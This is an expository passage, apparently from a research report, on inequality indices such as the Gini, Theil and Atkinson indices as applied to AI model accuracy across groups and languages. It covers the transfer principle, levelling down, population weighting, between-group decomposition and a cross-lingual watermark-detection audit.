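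Measures based on accuracy suit cases in which a small difference in accuracy matters little. If a film recommender is right 99% of the time for one group and 99.5% for another, few people would object. Measures based on error suit cases in which each mistake does serious harm. If a medical model screens a million people with a disease in each of two groups and misses 1% of them in one group and 0.5% in the other, it misses 5,000 more cases in the first group.

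However, error-based measures can exaggerate trivial differences. Suppose a model is always right for 99 groups and right 99% of the time for the hundredth. Because all its errors fall on one group, the Gini of error and the normalised Gini are both 0.99. The fixed-number version of the normalised Gini is exactly 1, the value it would have if the model were always wrong for that group. The normalised standard deviation is 0.10, and the Gini of accuracy is 0.0001. If the developer fixes the remaining errors, accuracy is equal across groups, but the normalised indices and the Gini of error are undefined because their denominators are zero.

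## What the transfer principle assumes about performance

The entropy, Atkinson and Gini indices all rest on the transfer principle, by which moving benefit from a better-served to a worse-served unit lowers inequality. A government can move income this way by taxing one person and giving the money to another, but a developer cannot take five points of accuracy from the speakers of one dialect and give them to the speakers of another. It is therefore unclear why evaluators should accept this axiom when they measure inequality in accuracy.

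### Transfers without a handover

One reply is that the principle only compares two lists of scores with the same mean, and "transfer" describes how the lists differ. Suppose two companies build speech recognisers independently. One has accuracies of 0.60 and 0.80 for two dialects, and the other has 0.65 and 0.75. A transfer of 0.05 from the higher score to the lower would turn the first list into the second, so the second recogniser is more equal, even though neither company transferred any accuracy between dialects.

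This reply is correct but rarely applies, because two real models almost never have exactly the same average. If the second recogniser scored 0.65 and 0.76, the transfer principle alone could not rank the two recognisers. The evaluator would also need scale invariance or translation invariance to bring the two lists of scores to a common mean.

Another reply is that developers do trade one group's performance against another's when they train a model. The languages that a model learns share its limited number of parameters, and adding more of them can make it worse at each one. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. *ATLAS* (2025) models it with experiments on 11 sizes of model, from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and on training mixtures of up to 50 languages. In its formula, a model's prediction error on a language includes two terms that depend on K, the number of training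 languages:

A·K^φ / N^α and B·K^ψ / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the experiments determine the other constants. If φ is positive, adding languages to a model of fixed size raises the capacity term, A·K^φ / N^α, for every language already in it. The developer can prevent this by enlarging the model in proportion to K^(φ/α). The data term can move either way. If ψ is negative, the languages help one another, and if it is positive, they interfere.

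The total performance available is not fixed, unlike the total income in a transfer. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) concludes that the curse of multilinguality probably comes from limited model capacity and from mixtures that give too much influence to languages with low-quality data, not simply from adding languages. Adding Swahili text to a small model may make it worse in English, but also enlarging the model may prevent this.

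When performance does shift between groups, one group's gain rarely equals another's loss. In Lin's rebalancing of a news classifier, accuracy rose by 66 points on technology articles and fell by 12 on business articles. The gain was much larger than the loss, but the Gini index can also fall when the loss is larger. If business had lost 12 points and technology had gained only 2, the Gini would still have fallen, from 0.208 to 0.200.

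How much loss is acceptable depends on the inequality aversion ε, and people's intuitions about it are unstable. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) considers an ε of 2, at which a small transfer to someone with half the donor's income improves welfare even if 75% of the money is lost. Many people would hesitate to accept that. Applied to accuracy, the same ε would justify a loss of four points for a group at 0.90 in exchange for a gain of just over one point for a group at 0.45. Yet an ε of 2 seems reasonable when described as the view that a richer person should give up a given percentage of income so that a poorer one can gain the same percentage.

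### What a point of accuracy is worth

The transfer principle also assumes that a point of accuracy is worth the same at every level. Otherwise, a transfer of 0.05 may take more from one group than it gives to the other.

Suppose an update lowers one group's accuracy from 0.98 to 0.93 and raises another's from 0.60 to 0.65. Measured in accuracy, this is an equalising transfer, and the mean stays at 0.79. Measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, the better-served group falls from 3.89 to 2.59, a loss of 1.31, while the other rises from 0.41 to 0.62, a gain of 0.21. For the loss to equal the gain in log-odds, the better-served group's accuracy could fall only to about 0.975.

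The two groups end up closer together whether performance is measured as accuracy or as log-odds, but with more groups the choice of scale can determine whether inequality rises or falls. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.60 for one of 50 languages and 0.98 for the other 49, and an update raises accuracy by 0.05 for the worst-served language and lowers it by 0.05 for one of the others. The variance of accuracy falls from 0.0028 to 0.0022, but the variance of the log-odds rises from 0.238 to 0.240.

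Log-odds do not always give more weight to changes in the better-served group's score. If that group falls from 0.40 to 0.35 and a worse-served group rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the loss in log-odds is 0.21 and the gain is 0.29. The gain is larger because a change of 0.01 in the score changes the log-odds most near 0 and 1, and least at 0.50.

The right scale depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If users ask separate questions that matter equally, raw accuracy is the natural choice. After the update, one group gets five fewer right answers per 100 questions and the other gets five more, so the loss and the gain are equal.

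Raw accuracy is a poor measure of benefit when users need every step in a chain to be correct. Suppose a task has ten steps, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The update lowers the better-served group's chance of success from 82% to 48%, but raises the other group's only from 0.6% to 1.3%. For such tasks, the evaluator should calculate the index from the share of tasks completed. On that scale the update is not a transfer, because the average falls sharply.

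Test theory provides a separate justification for using log-odds. In a common model of exams, the log-odds of a right answer equal the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty, so equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability. Log-odds therefore suit an evaluator who wants to know how much more capable a model is in one language than in another. They are a weaker basis for measuring benefit, because users benefit from a model's ability only through its right answers.

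The transfer principle still applies when a score's zero point or unit changes. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25, and an evaluator may prefer the score (x − 0.25)/0.75, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. Every transfer in accuracy is still a transfer in the new score, but relative indices change. For model X, with accuracies of 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, the Gini rises from 0.125 to 0.214. The transfer principle requires only that equal steps in the score mean equal benefits, while scale invariance also requires a meaningful zero.

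### Do people accept these axioms for income?

Many people reject the transfer principle even for money. Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, tested it with a questionnaire. Respondents compared short lists of incomes and then answered questions about the same principles in words. They had some training in economics but had taken no courses on measuring inequality. Jancewicz, in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, reports that they were 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany, and repeats the questionnaire with about 130 students in Warsaw.

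The numerical question on transfers moved one unit of income from the middle person to the second-poorest, changing 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 to 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13. Only 35% of the original respondents answered that inequality had fallen, and 42% thought it had risen. To test the invariance axioms, the questionnaire doubled the incomes 5, 8 and 10, and separately added 5 to each. Supporters of scale invariance should say that inequality stayed the same after the doubling and fell after the addition. Supporters of translation invariance should say that it rose after the doubling and stayed the same after the addition.

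| Answers that fit the axiom | Original, numbers | Original, words | Warsaw, numbers | Warsaw, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer principle | 35% | 60% | 38% | 55% |
| Population principle | 58% | 66% | 51% | 60% |
| Scale invariance | 37% | 47% | 16% | 45% |
| Translation invariance | 17% | 35% | 26% | 60% |

Some of the disagreement came from confusion. In Warsaw, 24% answered that neither the doubling nor the addition changed inequality, although accepting both invariances conflicts with the transfer principle. When Jancewicz interviewed ten of the students, most of those who had given both answers ranked the lists differently once they saw them side by side. Many had not noticed that one of the questions involved a transfer.

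But students in the interviews also raised a real objection, that the first list had equal gaps and the change left the poorest person further behind everyone else. Later surveys support this explanation, because approval of a transfer depends on who gives and who receives. Amiel and Cowell (2000), in *Attitudes towards risk and inequality*, asked 587 students in seven countries about a society with incomes of 2, 5, 9, 20 and 30. Of these students, 74% said that a transfer of one unit from the richest person to the poorest reduced inequality, but only 40% said so of a transfer from the middle person to the second-poorest. Amiel, Cowell and Slottje (2004), in *Why Do People Violate the Transfer Principle?*, found corresponding figures of 54% and 34% among economics students at 17 American universities. Only 10% of those students agreed with the principle on every question.

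*Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (Aymeric and Magdalou, 2025) reports the largest test outside universities, a survey of 1,028 adults broadly representative of the French population. Each respondent judged 40 transfers of one unit among five people. Respondents accepted that the transfer reduced inequality in 38% of cases, took a neutral position in 42% and thought the opposite in 20%. More than half failed at least one of four check questions, in which one of the two lists being compared was perfectly equal, so these percentages partly reflect carelessness or misunderstanding.

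Among the 448 who passed every check, approval was higher but varied in the same way:

| Who gives and who receives | Reduces inequality | Neutral | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest to poorest | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| Someone else to poorest | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| Richest to someone else | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Neither richest nor poorest involved | 39% | 42% | 18% |

Even in the last row, more people were neutral than thought the transfer made things worse. This is weaker evidence against the axiom than the original questionnaire's 42%.

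Aymeric and Magdalou also estimated how much weight each of the 448 respondents gave to people at different ranks. For 70% of respondents, a model with rank weights fitted better than a sum of transformed incomes like Atkinson's, and the median respondent's weights were almost exactly those of the Gini index. But weights differed widely between respondents, so the Gini represents the median view better than it represents most individuals' views.

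These results support some measures that fail the transfer principle. The best-worst gap and the worst-group score ignore transfers that involve neither the best nor the worst group, and many of the French respondents similarly disregarded such changes in income. Researchers don't seem to have run a comparable experiment on accuracy, where respondents might care less about who falls behind whom.

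Philosophers also disagree with economists about scale invariance. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, finds it hard to deny that inequality is worse when some people are at 2,000 and others at 1,000 than when they are at 20 and 10. By the same reasoning, a model with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.45 is more unequal than one with 0.20 and 0.10, although both have a Gini of 0.167. Presentation may also affect these judgements. *Communication matters* (2023), a survey experiment, tests whether people's views of the fairness of wealth inequality change when it is expressed in absolute amounts, percentages or multiples.

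### Levelling down

Suppose an update lowers performance from 0.70 to 0.60 for three of model X's groups and leaves the fourth at 0.30. The Gini falls from 0.125 to 0.107. This is levelling down, a reduction in inequality that makes better-served groups worse off and helps no one.

This result depends on scale invariance as well as the transfer principle, because the average falls from 0.60 to 0.525. Multiplying each new score by 8/7 restores the average to 0.60 and gives 0.343 for the worst-served group and 0.686 for the others. That list differs from X only by small transfers to the worst-served group, so every relative index that respects transfers must fall. Absolute indices such as the variance also fall, because adding 0.075 to each new score restores the average and leaves a list more equal than X.

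The equally distributed equivalent shows the damage because it takes the average into account. At an inequality aversion of 1, it drops from 0.566 to 0.505.

A developer can cause levelling down by following a standard method. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) describes how researchers usually train fair models: they maximize predictive performance subject to a constraint, such as a maximum difference in accuracy between groups. If the maximum difference is 0.30 and the developer can't improve the group whose accuracy is 0.30, the only way to comply is to cut the other groups' accuracy to 0.60.

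Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that this problem is widespread. They observe that most researchers define fairness as reducing gaps between groups while preserving as much accuracy as possible, and that many of the resulting methods make every group worse off. They consider this definition an oversimplified view of equality that the field has adopted by default.

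One way to avoid the problem is to set a minimum accuracy for each group instead of a maximum gap between groups. If every group must score at least 0.45, the developer has no reason to lower any group's accuracy unless doing so helps the worst-served group. But this rule ignores all inequality above the minimum, so a model with accuracies of 0.45 and 0.99 would pass.

### Equality or priority

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two reasons for wanting to help the worst off. Telic egalitarians, as he called them, think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. On his Priority View, benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, but comparisons with other people are irrelevant. Parfit compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were below them.

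A telic egalitarian would say the cut to model X is an improvement in one respect, because it brings the groups closer together, even if the losses outweigh that improvement. On the Priority View, the cut is not an improvement in any respect. Those who find the egalitarian's view of the cut absurd treat it as a reason to reject telic egalitarianism, an argument Parfit named the levelling-down objection.

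An inequality index measures what telic egalitarians object to, which is inequality itself. Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent fits the Priority View, because the value of a group's accuracy depends only on how accurate the model is for that group. The Gini's equivalent does not quite fit, because its weights depend on how a group ranks among the others. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, raised a similar choice between giving everyone an equal chance of a benefit and minimising harm to the least advantaged.

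Temkin defends equality by arguing against the assumption behind the objection, that a situation can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. Suppose saints fare equally well in two worlds, but sinners fare better in the first, where they do better than the saints. The first world is worse for nobody, but many people would still consider it less just. Temkin adds that the Priority View also conflicts with the spirit of the assumption, because on that view benefiting a worse-off person is better than benefiting a better-off one, even when the total benefit to people is the same.

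Temkin therefore accepts that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is. This does not mean that anyone should blind the sighted, because equality is only one value among several. Parfit (2012) replied that if levelling down has nothing in its favour, a theory that implies it is partly good is mistaken about what makes outcomes better, even if the theory's overall verdict is right.

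Evaluators can reject the cut to model X without settling this dispute. Temkin would weigh the loss of accuracy against the gain in equality, while a supporter of the Priority View would count only the loss. Either way, evaluators need to know how well each group is served, which the index leaves out.

In some uses of AI, making a model worse for one group helps another. Suppose job applicants use model X to prepare applications for the same posts. Making it less helpful to three groups improves the fourth group's prospects, so the change is not levelling down in the strict sense. When people dictate private notes, however, a worse transcript for one speaker does not help another. A limit on performance gaps may also help indirectly, by pushing a company to improve its service to the worst-served group rather than sell everyone else a worse product. Whether companies respond this way is an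 empirical question.

Parfit also described deontic egalitarianism, which holds that inequality is unjust only if it results from wrongdoing. This view could explain why a developer who neglected to collect recordings of a dialect owes its speakers a better speech recogniser, without implying that there is any benefit in making the recogniser worse for other people.

### What to report beside the index

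An evaluator can rely on the transfer principle when the models being compared have the same average accuracy and a point of accuracy is worth roughly the same to each group. Separate questions of similar importance come close to meeting the second condition, but long tasks do not. Updates to a model usually change the average, so an evaluator needs to report other figures alongside the index. The table shows four updates to model X, all of which lower the Gini.

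| Update | Accuracies | Mean | Gini | Equivalent at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.125 | 0.566 |
| Worst-served group improves | 0.45, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.638 | 0.074 | 0.627 |
| Equal exchange | 0.45, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.600 | 0.063 | 0.593 |
| Costly exchange | 0.35, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.575 | 0.098 | 0.557 |
| Levelling down | 0.30, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.107 | 0.505 |

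The Gini is lowest after the equal exchange, but improving only the worst-served group brings that group to the same accuracy without lowering any other group's. The mean and the equivalent are both highest after that improvement. The evaluator should report each group's score before and after the update, to show which groups lost accuracy, and state the scale on which equal changes count equally.

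Even with all these figures, it is a matter of judgement whether three groups should lose five points each so that the worst-served group can gain five. The equivalent falls from 0.566 to 0.557 at an inequality aversion of 1, but rises from 0.525 to 0.535 at an aversion of 2.

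## Individuals or groups: anonymity, weights and decomposition

A table of group scores does not show how many people belong to each group, or how differently a model serves people within one group. An evaluator can instead calculate an index from each person's benefit, but that index can fall while inequality between groups rises. This may have happened with health in Britain between 1955 and 1972. *Utility and limitations of measures of health inequities* recounts that the Black report found steadily growing differences in mortality between social classes in England and Wales. Le Grand and Rabin measured how much individual lifespans varied, and concluded that health had become more equal.

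### What anonymity leaves out

*Social justice, epidemiology and health inequalities* notes that economists use "inequality" to mean variation among individuals, while public health researchers in Britain use it to mean differences among social groups. According to *Scoping review of the World Health Organization's underlying equity discourses*, a WHO initiative from 1995 to 1998 aimed to reduce differences between groups, but WHO researchers from 1998 to 2003 emphasised differences between individuals.

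Anonymity is plausible when the units are people, because a wrong answer should count the same whoever gets it. An index over individuals also needs no list of groups, so it can reflect bad service to people for a reason nobody thought to record, such as an unusual way of speaking.

The objection to anonymity is that discrimination depends on who gets the bad service. Suppose a speech recogniser fails for one person in ten. An anonymous index over individuals has the same value whether the failures fall on people at random, which makes the recogniser unreliable, or all fall on speakers of one dialect, which shuts those speakers out. Health researchers had a similar argument when Murray and colleagues proposed comparing countries by differences among individuals, without reference to social groups. Braveman and colleagues replied that health inequity is a moral concept about differences between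 groups.

Calculating the index from group averages takes group membership into account, but anonymity then applies to the groups. So unlike the concentration index, the Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices still ignore which groups are already disadvantaged.

A measure can also drop anonymity without using groups. A recommender system may do worse for a user with rare tastes without treating that user unfairly. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, therefore average the gaps in recommendation quality over all pairs of users, multiplying each gap by the similarity of the two users' past choices, so that a gap between users with nothing in common hardly counts. In their tests of seven recommenders on four data sets, the measure tended to rate the less accurate recommenders as fairer. One likely reason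 is that it does not divide by the average score, so the gaps shrink when every score is low.

### When each answer is right or wrong

If each person's benefit is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, an index over individuals contains no information beyond the model's accuracy. Suppose n people each ask one question and k of them get a right answer. All lists with k ones and n − k zeros are reorderings of one another, so by anonymity the index can depend only on k and n. By the population principle, repeating the whole list leaves the index unchanged, so 6 right answers out of 10 must give the same value as 60 out of 100. The index can therefore depend only on k/n, the model's accuracy p.

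For the Gini index, a random pair of people differs with probability 2p(1 − p), and dividing by twice the mean leaves 1 − p. For the Theil index, people with a benefit of 0 contribute nothing, and the others each have 1/p times the mean:

Theil = p · (1/p) · ln(1/p) = −ln p.

The generalized entropy index with α = 2 is (1 − p)/(2p), where p is the model's accuracy. At an accuracy of 60%, the three indices are 0.40, 0.51 and 0.33, regardless of who gets the wrong answers.

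Relative indices that satisfy the transfer principle must also rank the more accurate model as more equal. The Lorenz curve stays at zero for the fraction 1 − p of people with wrong answers, then rises in a straight line to 100%. Higher accuracy moves the start of that line to the left, so the curves of two models never cross. Reporting a model's Gini over individuals alongside its accuracy therefore adds no information.

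Only the between-group part measures differences between groups. Models X (0.30, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70) and Y (0.45, 0.45, 0.60, 0.90) both have an average accuracy of 0.60, so both have a total of 0.333 at α = 2. The between-group part is 0.042 for X and 0.047 for Y, and the within-group part makes up the rest. If a developer narrows the gaps between groups and average accuracy stays the same, the within-group part rises by exactly as much as the between-group part falls. This rise is no reason for concern, because it means only that group membership predicts less well who gets a right answer.

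The result also holds for several other common definitions of group fairness besides equal accuracy, including equal false positive rates and equal acceptance rates. Speicher and colleagues list a benefit function for each, and all of these functions take only the values 0 and 1, so an index over individuals depends only on the overall rate. Their own scale of 0, 1 and 2 adds a little information, because the index then depends on the overall rates of false positives and false negatives, but it still doesn't show who bears the errors.

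Asking each person several questions gives individuals different scores, but some of the differences are due to chance. If everyone has a 60% chance of a right answer on each of ten independent questions, the index at α = 2 will be about 0.033, even though the model serves everyone equally well.

### Individual inequality as a proxy for group gaps

Evaluators often lack the data to compare groups. Companies may not know their users' race or age, and in some fields, such as insurance and lending, collecting this information can be illegal. An index over individuals would be a useful substitute if it rose and fell with the gaps between groups.

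*Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) begins with a toy example showing that reducing inequality across a population need not make its groups more equal. Six people in two groups of three share 200 units of a resource. Amounts of 10, 20 and 30 in one group and 40, 50 and 50 in the other reproduce the paper's figures. The Gini is 0.25, and each group's average differs from the overall average by 13.33. If the person with 10 swaps amounts with a person who has 50, the Gini stays at 0.25 but the two group averages become equal. If people instead transfer units only within their own groups, so that the amounts become 20, 20 and 20 in one and 45, 50 and 45 in the other, the Gini falls to 0.21 but the gap between the groups stays the same.

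Ghosh and colleagues used Twitter data to study whether the two move together in practice. Their sample was 174,600 users whose accounts other researchers had linked to US voter records and who had tweeted at least once in every month of 2021. These users wrote 269 million tweets. For each day, the researchers added up each user's likes and retweets, then calculated the Gini index and the share held by the top 1% of users. They compared these with two measures of the gaps between groups defined by gender, race, age or political affiliation. One was the average distance of the group averages from their mean. The other, a worst-case measure, was 1 minus the ratio of the lowest group average to the highest.

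The rank correlations with the average distance reached 0.61 for single attributes and 0.78 for pairs, such as age and gender. Correlations with the worst-case measure were weaker. The correlations for political affiliation were weak, and one was not statistically significant.

Part of the difference between the two measures may come from how they treat scale. If every author gets twice as many likes on a busy day, the average distance doubles, but the Gini and the worst-case measure stay the same. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the correlations are stronger for combined attributes because the Gini may reflect inequality across groupings that analysts rarely examine. Another possible explanation is that combining attributes makes the groups smaller, so one author with a viral tweet can raise both the Gini and the average of that author's group.

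The researchers stress that their results are correlations, and propose A/B tests to find out whether reducing overall inequality narrows the gaps. Likes also vary enormously between authors, unlike right-or-wrong answers. When a question-answering model is scored on one question per person, the Gini equals the error rate, so it can serve as a proxy for group gaps only if those gaps shrink as accuracy improves.

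### Whether a language or a speaker counts once

An evaluator with group scores must decide how much each group counts. *Equity-Oriented Monitoring in the Context of Universal Health Coverage* distinguishes weighted measures, which account for each group's size, from unweighted ones, which treat all groups as equally large. The choice can make an index several times larger or smaller, for example when a model has an accuracy of 0.60 for one group and 0.90 for another, and one group is much larger than the other.

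| Share of people in the worse-served group | Average accuracy | Entropy index, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.897 | 0.0006 |
| 10% | 0.870 | 0.005 |
| 50% (the same as equal weights) | 0.750 | 0.020 |
| 90% | 0.630 | 0.010 |

With population weights, bad service to a small minority barely affects the index. This can be defended because fewer people are affected, but each member of the minority is 30 points worse off than the majority whatever the group's size. A weighted index can also change without any change in the model. If the worse-served group grows from 10% to 50% of users, the index almost quadruples.

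For languages, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, offer a range of weights between the two extremes. If language l has n_l speakers, its weight is

d_l = n_l^τ / Σ_k n_k^τ.

Languages can be weighted in proportion to their number of speakers raised to the power τ, so that every language counts equally at τ = 0 and every speaker does at τ = 1. One measure divides each language's score by the best possible score and takes the weighted average. This measures how well technology meets demand, not how unequal it is, but the same weights work in an inequality index. For example, if one language has a billion speakers and an accuracy of 0.90, and another has ten million speakers and an accuracy of 0.60, the smaller language has a weight of 50% at τ = 0, 14% at τ = 0.4 and 1% at τ = 1. The entropy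 index falls from 0.020 to 0.007 and then to 0.0005.

Blasi and colleagues show how the choice of τ changes which languages developers should work on first. Weighting languages by their number of speakers (τ = 1) favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which already have good technology. Intermediate values favour large but poorly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and values near zero favour languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. *GlobalBench* (2023), a benchmark that tracks progress across 6,671 languages, uses τ = 0.4 as a compromise. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) reports the weighted average for Indian languages together with a Gini index in which each language counts once.

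An evaluator who wants to know how many people a technology leaves out should count speakers. Counting languages suits the concern that every community should be able to use its own language, but the result then depends heavily on which languages are listed. *GlobalBench* treats languages without test data as having a score of zero for practical purposes. Under that rule, if only 17 of 6,500 languages have a score, the Gini across languages is at least 0.997, however evenly the model serves those 17.

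When every label counts once, relabelling can change the index too. Suppose a developer reports accuracies of 0.60 and 0.90 for two languages, then splits the better-served language into ten regional varieties, all at 0.90. The entropy index drops from 0.020 to 0.005, although nobody's service has changed. Weighting by number of speakers prevents this, because the ten varieties share the original language's weight. The population principle doesn't, because it applies only when the evaluator copies every group.

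This remedy does not work for wealth. Yaish and colleagues prove that no index can both satisfy the transfer principle and stay the same whenever a person splits a holding across several accounts. The remedy works for accuracy because splitting a language's speakers into two groups leaves both groups with the same accuracy, whereas splitting a holding divides the money.

Even with population weights, an evaluator still has to choose how finely to divide languages whose varieties have different scores. Blasi and colleagues found that question answering was about 10% less useful to speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to speakers in Kenya, a difference that a single score for Swahili would hide.

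### What a between-group share means

Researchers often report the between-group part of an entropy index as a percentage of the total. This percentage depends heavily on the number of groups. Speicher and colleagues prove that dividing groups more finely, for example by race and gender instead of race alone, can never lower the between-group part, because it adds a weighted sum of the inequality among subgroup averages within each old group. That sum is zero if the subgroups within each old group have identical averages, and positive otherwise.

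Model Y's four groups belong to two languages. If each person asks one right-or-wrong question, the between-group share at α = 2 is 9% for the two languages and 14% for the four groups. If every person is a separate group, the share is 100%. So a larger share for a finer grouping is not evidence that the finer grouping matters more.

The between-group share also depends on how many questions each person asks. Suppose two equally large groups have accuracies of 0.60 and 0.90, everyone in a group has the same chance of a right answer, and errors are independent. The share is then 12% with one question per person, about 58% with ten and 93% with a hundred, because more questions average out the luck of individual answers, which counts as within-group inequality. A reader who saw only the 12% might conclude that group membership hardly matters, despite the large gap of 30 points.

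*Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions* (Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues, 2005) describes a study of Malaysia in the 1970s, which found that ethnic differences accounted for only 15% of income inequality and recommended that the government concentrate on inequality within ethnic groups. Ravi Kanbur objected that differences between groups can matter even when their share is small, because they can threaten social stability once they pass a certain threshold.

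Elbers and colleagues add that between-group shares of inequality are hard to compare across countries. Race accounted for 8% of income inequality in the United States, 16% in Brazil and 38% in South Africa. But non-white groups made up 28%, 50% and 80% of these populations, and the number of racial categories also differed. They propose dividing the between-group part by the largest value it could have with the same number and sizes of groups. By this measure, South Africa's figure rises from 38% to more than 50%. Brazil and Panama both have shares of about 16% before this adjustment, but Panama's rises to over a third while Brazil's barely changes.

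For the two groups with accuracies of 0.60 and 0.90, and one question per person, the most unequal split of the right answers would give accuracies of 0.50 and 1. The observed between-group inequality is 36% of the maximum, which that split would produce, and 12% of total inequality. The 36% figure depends on how the groups are defined. If the evaluator splits each group into two halves with the same accuracy, the maximum rises and the ratio falls to 12%.

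Comparing with random groupings gives a clearer reference point. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured how often detectors caught watermarked text in 11 languages, using six watermarking methods and three language models. Watermarks are hidden statistical signals that let a detector recognise AI-written text. The team then used the entropy index at α = 2 to test whether differences in detection followed language families.

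Six of the eight families contained only one language, and a one-language family has no internal inequality. Even random groupings therefore have a high between-family share. For n languages randomly assigned to k groups, the expected share at α = 2 is (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is 7/10 here. Nemecek and colleagues compared the observed shares with those from all 4,620 ways of assigning the languages to families of the same sizes.

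| | Observed share, average | Median of random groupings | Proportion of random groupings at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, base models | 89.4% | 69.8% | 0.2% |
| Detection, instruction-tuned models | 88.1% | 70.0% | 1.1% |
| Text quality, base models | 69.3% | 71.6% | 57% |
| Text quality, instruction-tuned models | 90.8% | 68.9% | 3.9% |

The averages include only combinations of method and model with an index of at least 0.001. The detection results remained statistically significant after a correction for four tests, but the 90.8% for text quality did not. Without the random groupings, the 69.3% for base models would have looked like a strong family pattern.

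A single language can also produce a high between-family share. The highest index for detection was 3.787, and 99.9% of it was between families. The detector caught 42% of the Hindi texts and at most 2% of the texts in any other language, and Hindi was the only language in its family.

Nemecek and colleagues report that language families accounted for more of the inequality than writing systems did in every combination with non-trivial differences. This was inevitable because no family in the study used more than one writing system, so grouping by family divides the languages more finely. Comparing two-way splits is more informative. Among instruction-tuned models, splitting the languages into Indo-European and others accounted for more inequality than random groupings in 8 of 18 combinations, but splitting them into Latin and other scripts did so in only one.

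The evidence for a family pattern is limited. Only the Germanic family (English and Dutch) and the Romance family (French, Spanish and Portuguese) included more than one language. Among these five languages alone, the median between-family share was 36.3% for base models and 24.4% for instruction-tuned ones, compared with about 25% expected by chance. For the instruction-tuned models, the family pattern therefore seems to reflect similarity among the five European languages more than a difference between the two families.

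### Giving priority to gaps between groups

An evaluator who objects to all inequality, but more strongly to inequality between groups, can combine the within-group and between-group parts in one index. The index in *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others* (Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine, 2024) has two parameters. ω is the aversion to inequality within groups, and β, which must be at least as large, is the aversion to inequality between them.

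The central axiom concerns transfers that increase inequality. Taking income from someone in an advantaged group and giving it to a richer member of that group is bad, but taking it from a poorer person in a disadvantaged group and giving it to the same recipient is worse, because it also widens the gap between the groups.

The calculation applies Atkinson's method twice. For n groups with m members each, the equally distributed equivalent of group j is

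e_j = [ (1/m) Σ_k x_jk^(1−ω) ]^(1/(1−ω)),

and the equivalent for the whole population is

W = [ (1/n) Σ_j e_j^(1−β) ]^(1/(1−β)).

When a parameter equals 1, the geometric mean replaces the corresponding formula. The index is 1 − W/μ. If β = ω, it is the ordinary Atkinson index, and if ω = 0, it depends only on the group averages.

Model Y's four scores can illustrate the effect if they now belong to four dialects of two languages. The two dialects that score 0.45 belong to the same language in one case and to different languages in the other.

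| β | ω | (0.45, 0.45) and (0.60, 0.90) | (0.45, 0.60) and (0.45, 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.046 |

The ordinary Atkinson index in the top row has the same value in both cases. The other indices are higher when the two worst-served dialects belong to the same language.

Fleurbaey and colleagues found that the choice of ω affected comparisons of real incomes. In 2005, Spain had the most income inequality of four European countries, but the least inequality between groups defined by circumstances such as gender, birthplace and parents' education. Spain's rank depended on how much weight inequality within those groups received. In the United States, average income and a welfare measure that counted only inequality between ethnic groups both rose between 2000 and 2002, but the combined measure,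 which also counted inequality within those groups, fell.

The index gives each group equal weight. Its formula assumes groups of equal size. For unequal groups, Fleurbaey and colleagues suggest several adjustments, one of which rescales every group to the same number of members. A language with ten million speakers would then count as much as one with a billion.

Right-or-wrong benefits limit the index further, as they do the ordinary Atkinson index. With one question per person, a group's equivalent depends only on its accuracy if ω is below 1, and a single wrong answer reduces the equivalent to zero if ω is 1 or more. An evaluator with such data can set ω to 0 and use β alone to decide how much gaps between group accuracies matter.

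## Measuring unequal preference satisfaction

Many chatbot requests have no right answer. Users want different things from a wedding speech or a discussion of abortion, so an evaluator has to measure their satisfaction rather than the model's accuracy. The arithmetic behind the Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices is not valid for many satisfaction scores, even though they look much like accuracies.

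### Ratings, win rates and reward scores

Ratings are the most direct measure of preference satisfaction. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The researchers preferred ratings to simple choices partly because ratings show how strongly someone prefers an answer, but they acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

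A win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons in which people, or an AI model standing in for them, prefer a model's answer to an opponent's. Developers also use such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r and predicts which answer people will prefer. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula:

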